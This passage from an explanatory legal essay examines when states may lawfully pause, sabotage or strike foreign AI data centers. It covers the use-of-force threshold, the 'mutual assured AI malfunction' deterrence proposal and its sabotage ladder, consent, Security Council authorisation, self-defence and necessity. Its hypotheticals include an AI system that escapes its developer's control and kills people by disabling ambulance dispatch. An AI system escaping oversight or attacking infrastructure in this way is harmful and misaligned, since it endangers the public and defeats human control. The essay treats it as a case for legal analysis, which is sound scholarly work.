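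If patients die, the operation could be force even under the physical-damage test. The United States says an operation that "proximately" results in death would likely be force, so it matters how directly the operation caused the death. Directness is also one of the Tallinn Manual's factors. The hospital's generators normally start after a power cut. A patient may die only because a generator fails, fuel runs out or an ambulance arrives late, and the acting state could blame any of those events.

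That defence is stronger if the state could not have expected the deaths. Because Australia counts foreseeable indirect consequences, a planner who knows that a hospital has fuel for only one day cannot claim that deaths on the third day were unforeseeable. On the Australian approach, the operation might be force even if engineers restored the power in time and everyone survived. The same might be true under the American wording, which refers to imminent threats of death or injury as well as actual harm.

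Lawyers who think Article 2(4) has a minimum threshold might still argue that one death is not enough. A state planning the operation should not rely on this, since it cannot know in advance how many people will die. The same reasoning applies to a long pause or network block that leads to deaths, though those methods give the state a better chance of sparing the hospital. A power cut to the whole district is the worst of the non-explosive methods because it endangers people the state has no reason to affect.

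A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should not breach their legal obligations by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing the services it provides to the public. CCDCOE does not regard this as a separate legal ban, because the group called it a voluntary recommendation and limited it to conduct that already breaks international law. The recommendation still gives the host state strong grounds for a political complaint.

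### What happens if the acting state misjudges the line?

If the acting state wrongly decides that its operation is not force, its countermeasures defence fails, even if the mistake was honest and the host state committed the first breach. The host state remains responsible for failing to stop the AI system, but the acting state is also responsible for an unlawful use of force and must repair the damage. If it ruined all the chips, the claim for equipment alone would be $1.5 billion.

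The host state also becomes an injured state with its own right to respond. It may take countermeasures that don't involve force or, if the operation was an armed attack, use force in self-defence. Under either the American view or Simma's, it might be allowed some force even if the operation fell short of an armed attack. France has said that a use of force with limited or reversible effects may not amount to an armed attack, which is another reason to prefer pausing a data center to damaging it permanently.

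Misjudging whether an operation crossed the use-of-force threshold would usually matter more to the acting state than to the host state, because the acting state's whole justification depends on having stayed below it. On the prevailing view, the host state has the same options on either side of the threshold unless the operation was an armed attack, so it may have little need to prove that the operation was a use of force.

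A host state that identifies the attacker late may have fewer lawful responses. In the CCDCOE exercise, investigators identify the source only after the power is back. The usual view is that force is by then no longer necessary to repel an ongoing attack, although some scholars would sometimes allow it to prevent further attacks. A government that learns months later who ruined its chips could claim compensation, but it would have a weak case for responding with a missile strike.

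A drone strike on the invented site would also make the laws of war apply between the two states, including the limits on belligerent reprisals, which are irrelevant to a peaceful dispute. Just Security argues that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which included strikes on the data centers, undeniably started an international armed conflict with both countries.

The two governments may also classify the same operation differently. Lawyers at the US Defense Department warned in 2020 that a targeted state may consider an operation to be force even if the acting state does not. The host state will see its machines stop, and it may decide how to respond in the hours before it knows whether they can restart. The acting state can reduce this danger by announcing that the pause is temporary and explaining what would end it.

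An operation that stays below the threshold is lawful only if it responds to a prior breach by the host state and meets the conditions on notice, proportionality and reversibility. A one-hour pause meant to punish the AI company would fail those tests even though nobody would call it force. On the strict French and African Union view of sovereignty, the host state could take countermeasures in response to an unjustified pause.

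### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for disabling foreign AI projects is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other if both would be destroyed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied this reasoning to superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

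"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the system. If it kept control, it might dominate every other state, and if it lost control, the AI might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have less reason to race ahead. The paper claims that this situation already exists, since large data centers are expensive, visible and difficult to protect. It recommends that governments preserve this vulnerability and make their willingness to act widely understood.

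The paper's escalation ladder ranks actions by severity. It starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as stealing weights or quietly degrading a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary and recommends that governments develop better cyber options, partly to avoid such attacks.

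The ladder's categories do not match the legal ones. It classes computer attacks that make AI chips fail more often as covert, but international law has no exception for secret force, and burned-out chips are physical damage that might amount to force. Its category of open cyberattacks includes both deleting code, which is probably not force, and attacking a power plant, which could kill patients in hospitals that lose power. A government that assumed force begins only with the ladder's physical attacks might therefore use force well before it expected to.

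A more basic problem is that MAIM responds to danger rather than to a breach of international law. No general rule forbids a country to build a powerful AI model, so there is usually no breach to justify countermeasures, as Corn and Jensen concluded about China's research. Even reversible sabotage then needs another justification, unless sovereignty is interpreted so narrowly that the sabotage breaks no rule. Secretly lowering a model's quality is also a strange way to induce compliance, because the other government may not realise that anyone wants it to change its behaviour.

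A treaty could partly solve this. If two governments agreed to limit certain training projects and one broke the agreement, the other could take countermeasures, plausibly including a remote pause of the prohibited project. A missile strike would still be barred, however serious the breach. The paper supports inspections and other ways of checking what rivals are doing, which would make such a treaty easier to enforce.

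Two of its other recommendations would also reduce the legal problems: building large AI data centers in remote places and distinguishing dangerous projects from everyday AI services. If the host state in the invented case had done both, the hospital records would probably be in another building, and a power cut at the AI site would not black out a district. A strike would still be a use of force, but it would endanger fewer people.

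### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable but AI progress is gradual, so a rival may never find an obvious moment to act. The rival may not know how advanced a project is, and developers can rebuild a destroyed site or move training elsewhere. Fear of retaliation might also deter sabotage. They note that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

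In a reply under the article, a defender of the paper proposes a clearer limit of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. This would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and intervene. Another commenter argues that the gap between two countries' capabilities is what matters, so stealing a rival's weights can serve the same purpose as damaging its project.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the theory was to come true, using the example of China trying to stop an American project. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The theory requires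 all three, and multiplying the probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, and small changes to each would alter the result considerably.

Delaney also considers the argument that gradual escalation could show where a state's limits are. China might begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anyone used missiles. This may be sensible strategy, but each attack needs its own legal justification, and a state cannot justify an unlawful attack as a warning of a worse one. His list of possible actions includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, which would violate the right to life as well as the host state's sovereignty.

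The reply about automated research reasonably answers the claim that no clear limit is possible. It does not solve the legal problem, because a limit that one government sets on its own does not legally bind other states. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about effectiveness also matter legally, because it is harder to argue that destroying a data center was necessary if the developer can move the project to another site within weeks.

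### Is announcing the policy already a threat of force?

Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as force. In its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ (1996) said that the threat and use of force "stand together", in the sense that if a particular use of force would be illegal, so is threatening it. It added that a state may not threaten force against another "to cause it to follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". Whether to build advanced AI is a political and economic choice, so a government that threatened to bomb a rival's data center to influence that choice would come very close to the Court's example.

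The Court accepted that states sometimes announce that they have weapons for use in self-defence. It said that whether such an announcement is a threat under Article 2(4) depends on several factors, so it did not hold that deterrence is always illegal. Under nuclear deterrence, a state typically promises to use force if someone attacks it, whereas under MAIM, it promises sabotage if someone pursues a research project. A physical strike on that basis would usually come before any armed attack, and for lawyers this is the most important difference from nuclear deterrence. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but no state argued before the Court that it could lawfully threaten force that would be illegal to use.

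According to Hood and Cormier (2026) in *'All Options Are on the Table'*, a statement counts as a threat only if it promises force, explicitly or by implication, and the state making it communicates it to a specific target. It must also be credible, which only requires a good reason to believe that the state is seriously considering force. Vague language, such as a promise to use all available tools, can be enough.

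Hood and Cormier think most nuclear deterrence policies do not violate Article 2(4) because they address the whole world rather than one country. By the same reasoning, a general statement of MAIM might not violate it either. But Hood and Cormier also consider context. They concluded that Vladimir Putin was threatening NATO countries when he warned "any potential aggressor" on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although he named none of them. Very few countries can build the most advanced AI, so a warning to "any state seeking superintelligence" could have an equally obvious target.

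Another of Hood and Cormier's examples resembles MAIM more closely. In 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test, the United States flew a nuclear-capable bomber over South Korea and said its military activities were a response to North Korea's recent provocation. Hood and Cormier regard this as an unlawful threat, because the tests were worrying but neither an armed attack nor evidence of an imminent one. If a state may not threaten force to stop another country from testing nuclear weapons, it is hard to see why it could threaten it to stop a training run.

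Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections and other transparency from rivals. In Japan's description, a state threatens force when it shows that it intends to use force unless another state accepts its arguments or demands. A demand for inspections would fit that description if it were backed by a warning of missile strikes, but not if it were backed only by the threat of a remote pause. The state would still need a lawful basis for the pause.

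Deterrence such as MAIM works best when the rival knows exactly what will trigger an attack and believes it will come, but specific and credible warnings are also the easiest to classify as illegal threats. Delaney notes that ambiguity can deter too, since a state may hold back if it does not know where the limit lies. An ambiguous policy would be harder to classify as a threat, but it would also make misunderstandings more likely, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid.

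A forecast that a rival will become overwhelmingly powerful is not an attack, even if the forecast is correct. Supporters might answer that the survival of the state is at stake, and the ICJ did leave open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence in which its survival was in danger. But that exception, if it exists, still requires self-defence.

A government might make such a threat and suffer few consequences, since states condemn threats much less consistently than they condemn force. It could also avoid the problem by announcing only responses that are not force. The law of countermeasures normally requires a warning anyway, so the acting state could tell the host state that it will pause the AI system remotely if the damage continues and let it restart once the host state has made it safe.

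## What lawful grounds remain if only force would stop the system?

Article 50 limits only countermeasures, so a government that cannot justify a strike as a countermeasure may still have another legal ground for it. Corn and Jensen, in their summary for the Lieber Institute, list three such grounds: the host state's consent, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. A minority of lawyers would add necessity, at least for small operations.

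Suppose the acting state in the invented case has tried to pause the AI system remotely and failed, because its controls can no longer be reached from outside the building. Breaking the equipment is now the only way to stop the system, and the host state still refuses to help.

### Consent

Under Article 20 of the ILC Articles (United Nations, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001), a state's valid consent to another state's act makes that act lawful towards the consenting state, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. If the host government agrees to let foreign engineers blow up the transformer that feeds one hall, that consent does not allow them to destroy the building.

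The International Law Commission's commentary requires consent from someone with authority to speak for the state. A head of government could agree to a foreign military operation, but a provincial governor or the agency that licenses data centers almost certainly could not. The state must also give its consent freely and actually express it. The acting state therefore cannot rely on the argument that any sensible government would have agreed, or on an agreement it obtained by threatening to bomb the site.

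Consent should come before the operation. In a debate recorded by the International Law Commission (1979), one member argued that consent given afterwards is a waiver, which mitigates the wrong but does not make the act lawful. A waiver is still useful, because under Article 45 a state that has validly given up its claim can no longer hold the other state responsible.

The company that owns the data center cannot consent on the host state's behalf. It can turn off its own machines, and the ban on force would not apply because no state would have acted against another. It could also give the acting state's technicians a password, which would make a remote pause easier to defend to governments that object to *unauthorised* access. But the host state could reply that foreign officials need its permission as well as the owner's. The owner's invitation helps least when only force would stop the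 system, because a private company cannot authorise a foreign air force to bomb a building, even its own.

### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council can authorise force without the host state's consent. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It does not have to find an armed attack, or even a breach of international law. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though no state had caused the outbreak. The Council could presumably say the same of an AI system that nobody directs.

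That finding alone does not permit anyone to use force. Buchan (2023), in *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence*, notes that the Council declared Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands a breach of the peace in April 1982 and demanded that its troops leave, but did not authorise enforcement action. To authorise force under Article 42, the Council must also consider that measures short of force would be inadequate or have failed. In the invented case, the Council might first order every UN member to cut its network links with the site.

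A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto action against a data center on its own territory. All eleven large sites in the Maryland and Sandia study were in the United States or China, which makes the Council least useful against the most important hosts. The Council is more likely to act if the host is a smaller country that no permanent member wants to protect.

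### Can an AI system carry out an armed attack?

Without consent or a resolution, the acting state would probably claim self-defence, which requires an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, compared governments' published positions and found that most judge both uses of force and armed attacks by their consequences, but require graver consequences for an armed attack. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. Singapore would include a long outage of its critical infrastructure, and France would include considerable economic damage. The Netherlands warned that governments do not agree on whether an operation that causes no deaths, damage or destruction can qualify.

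Damaged networks alone would probably not meet this standard. Suppose that over three weeks the AI system disables the dispatch software of twelve ambulance services, and forty people die. Each outage might be too small to qualify on its own. Judge Simma would not have let the victim add them together, but France, Singapore and NATO accept that related computer operations can amount to one armed attack if they come from the same source or from several sources acting together. If the acting state could prove that the system caused all twelve outages, it would have a good argument for counting them as one armed attack.

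Identifying the attacker is harder. France, Brazil and the African Union hold that self-defence is allowed only if a state is behind the attack, although France made an exception for the Islamic State group, which it called a "quasi-State". The International Court of Justice suggested the same limit in 2004 and 2005. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Denmark and Poland also accept self-defence against attackers that are not states, as did most of the Tallinn Manual's experts. Supporters of this broader view can point out that Article 51 does not say who must carry out the attack, and that NATO treated the attacks of 11 September 2001 as grounds for collective self-defence.

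The debate about self-defence against non-state attackers concerns organised groups of people. Tsagourias, in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, distinguishes groups that serve as proxies for a state from groups that are largely independent, but even an independent group has members who decide to attack. If a criminal gang were directing the AI system, the acting state could use the ordinary arguments about non-state attackers, but a system that has escaped its developer's control may have no one directing it.

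A lawyer who wanted to extend self-defence to such a system could cite Buchan, who treats an armed attack as the infliction of grave force on a state, whether or not the act is unlawful. On that view, the forty deaths could count even if nobody intended them. Against this, the outages resemble a chemical spill that crosses a border. Governments respond to spills by demanding help and compensation, and do not claim to be under attack, even though a spill can kill more people than a raid. Most writers also require force to be intentional, which makes it harder to call unintended outages an armed attack. The claim of self-defence is therefore much weaker here than it would be against a terrorist group, even for governments that take the broader view.

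### A host state that is unwilling or unable to act

A missile aimed at the AI system would land in the host state, which has not attacked anyone. Some governments answer this objection with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a victim may use force against a non-state attacker on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the attack. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds this argument, stated or implied, in South Africa's defence of its operations against fighters in Zambia in 1980, in Turkey's defence of its operations in northern Iraq in 1996, and in the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

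The United States applied the doctrine to computer attacks in a 2014 submission to the UN. It said the victim must make a reasonable, good-faith effort to get the territorial state's consent, and must take reasonable measures to direct its force only at the non-state attackers. The acting state has already asked for consent and been refused, but it would have more trouble with the second condition, because a strike on the building would also destroy the servers of the hospital and every other tenant.

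France rejects the doctrine. In its view, a state's failure to stop attacks from its territory may justify countermeasures or a referral to the Security Council, but creates no exception to the ban on force. Brazil likewise allows only peaceful remedies. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position "not unreasonable as a matter of law" but ask how a victim could then respond effectively to the most serious attacks. They suggest measures based on the host state's lack of due diligence and perhaps a plea of necessity. In the invented case, measures short of force have already failed, so on the French view the acting state could only defend itself at home, keep up diplomatic pressure and bear the remaining harm.

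Terranova worries about a different host, a poor country that wants to stop an AI-enabled attack but lacks the means. Few governments can easily counter such attacks, so she predicts that stronger states would repeatedly find the poorest ones "unable" and enter their territory. She recommends dropping "unable" from the doctrine and keeping "unwilling". That change would not protect the host state in the invented case, which has plainly refused. It could also be hard to apply, because a government with no engineers who can stop the system may refuse rather than admit that.

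### How close must the attack be?

Most governments accept that a state may use force just before an armed attack, although the African Union calls the question controversial and notes that Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs". The traditional test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that carried supplies to rebels in British Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the ship, killing at least one American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

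Most of the Tallinn experts thought this test unworkable for computer attacks, which may arrive without warning and do their damage within seconds. They would let a state act when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would lose its last chance to defend itself if it waited. Australia has adopted that standard, and the United States uses a similar one outside cyberspace. France requires the attack to be imminent and certain, and rejects preventive force against merely possible threats.

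The looser standard could help a government that has found, say, a finished plan on the system's servers to open a dam the following night, but not one that fears what a rival's next model might be able to do. Developing AI is extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack, as Corn and Jensen concluded about China. The standard requires a commitment to attack as well as a disappearing opportunity to prevent it, and a company does not commit itself or its government to attacking anyone by training a model. Supporters of sabotage could reply that a country has to act before superintelligence exists because afterwards it will be too late, but that explains only why the opportunity might disappear.

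### Necessity

A state can plead necessity without an attack or an attacker, which makes the plea attractive when the danger comes from a machine. Under Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it wants to break rules out the plea.

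Most lawyers think that necessity cannot excuse force. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, Article 26 rules out the plea. Even if it is not, the Charter's drafters wrote its rules on force for emergencies and included exceptions for them. A further exception for grave danger would undermine those rules, because a government that could not prove an armed attack would plead necessity instead. Vidmar, in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, accordingly recognises only Security Council authorisation and self-defence as exceptions to the ban under the Charter.

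The minority argument is that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, which leaves room to excuse smaller uses of force. Roberto Ago, who long led the International Law Commission's work on the subject, raised this possibility in 1980 for limited incursions, such as those to neutralise a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border. The Commission left the question open. Its later commentary also cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested. That precedent is of limited use here because the ship, unlike a data center, lay outside any state's territory.

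In *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, Vidmar also explains why an excuse might do less harm than a new exception, comparing the ban to a speed limit. A rule that permits speeding for good reasons may encourage more people to speed than a strict rule whose breach a court can excuse after looking closely at the case. On this approach, the strike would remain illegal, but the acting state might escape responsibility. The comparison is imperfect because a government that bombs a data center, unlike most speeding drivers, may never have to face a judge.

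Suppose the acting state accepts the minority argument and sends a small team to destroy only the 500 accelerators running the AI system, 1% of the site's total, leaving the hospital's records available. With people dying every week and no other way to stop the system, the state's plea of necessity would be about as strong as a government could hope for. The plea would fail if the state's own intelligence service had helped the system escape, or if a copy elsewhere could continue the attacks. A missile strike on the whole site would be much harder to excuse because it would cut off a region's medical records, damaging an essential interest of the host state. Even a successful plea would leave open whether the acting state must pay for the chips.

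A government acting on a forecast would have more difficulty pleading necessity. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea partly because the environmental dangers Hungary described were still uncertain. Predictions that a future AI system will escape human control are even less certain.

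### Self-defence without force

If a state can stop an armed attack without force, self-defence might also justify its response, but lawyers usually treat self-defence only as an exception to the ban on force. Judge Rosalyn Higgins of the International Court of Justice doubted in 2004 that it covered non-forcible measures such as building a wall. Paddeu's *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness* explains that Article 21 of the ILC Articles excuses breaches of other rules, such as those in trade treaties, only when lawful defensive force causes them. On this view, a state that answers an armed attack with a non-forcible but otherwise unlawful measure has to justify it as a countermeasure.

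Buchan argues that self-defence covers any measure needed to repel an armed attack. He points out that the right is older than the ban on force. When Britain and the United States argued about the *Caroline*, international law did not yet prohibit force as such, so they treated the incident as a violation of American territory. Article 51 does not mention force, and NATO's founding treaty describes collective self-defence as whatever action each member thinks necessary, "including the use of armed force". He adds that a right to take a greater measure should include a right to take a lesser one, and it would be odd if a victim could bomb a server but not switch it off.

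Buchan's evidence from more recent practice is mixed. Israel expressly called its barrier in the occupied Palestinian territory a non-violent measure of self-defence, and no state in the General Assembly objected to that part of its reasoning, though the Court rejected the claim on other grounds. When European countries, Canada and Australia banned Argentine imports during the Falklands war, they referred to their "inherent rights", using the same adjective as Article 51. But the European notice to the Security Council did not mention self-defence, so Buchan has to infer it from the context.

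If he is right, a remote shutdown after an armed attack would have to meet fewer conditions.

| | As a countermeasure | As self-defence, according to Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| What must come first | A breach of international law by the host state | An armed attack, or an imminent one |
| Warning | Normally required | Not required, but the state must report to the Security Council |
| Reversible effects | Required as far as possible | Not required |
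| Help from other states at the victim's request | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Proportionality | Harm commensurate with the injury | No more than it takes to stop the attack |

Suppose that after the ambulance deaths, the acting state finds a way to delete the model weights remotely. Deletion makes a poor countermeasure, and the warning normally required first would give someone time to copy the files. On Buchan's view, the state could delete them in self-defence without notice, and could ask an ally with better hackers to do it. Self-defence would still require an armed attack, so it would not be available if the harm were less serious. Buchan also treats self-defence against non-state attackers as established, while Schmitt and Pakkam found governments divided on it. A system that nobody directs is a harder case still.

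If a remote shutdown is possible, that also limits what the acting state may do, whether or not Buchan is right about the shutdown's legal basis. Force in self-defence must be necessary, so the state may not launch a missile if deleting the weights would stop the attack.
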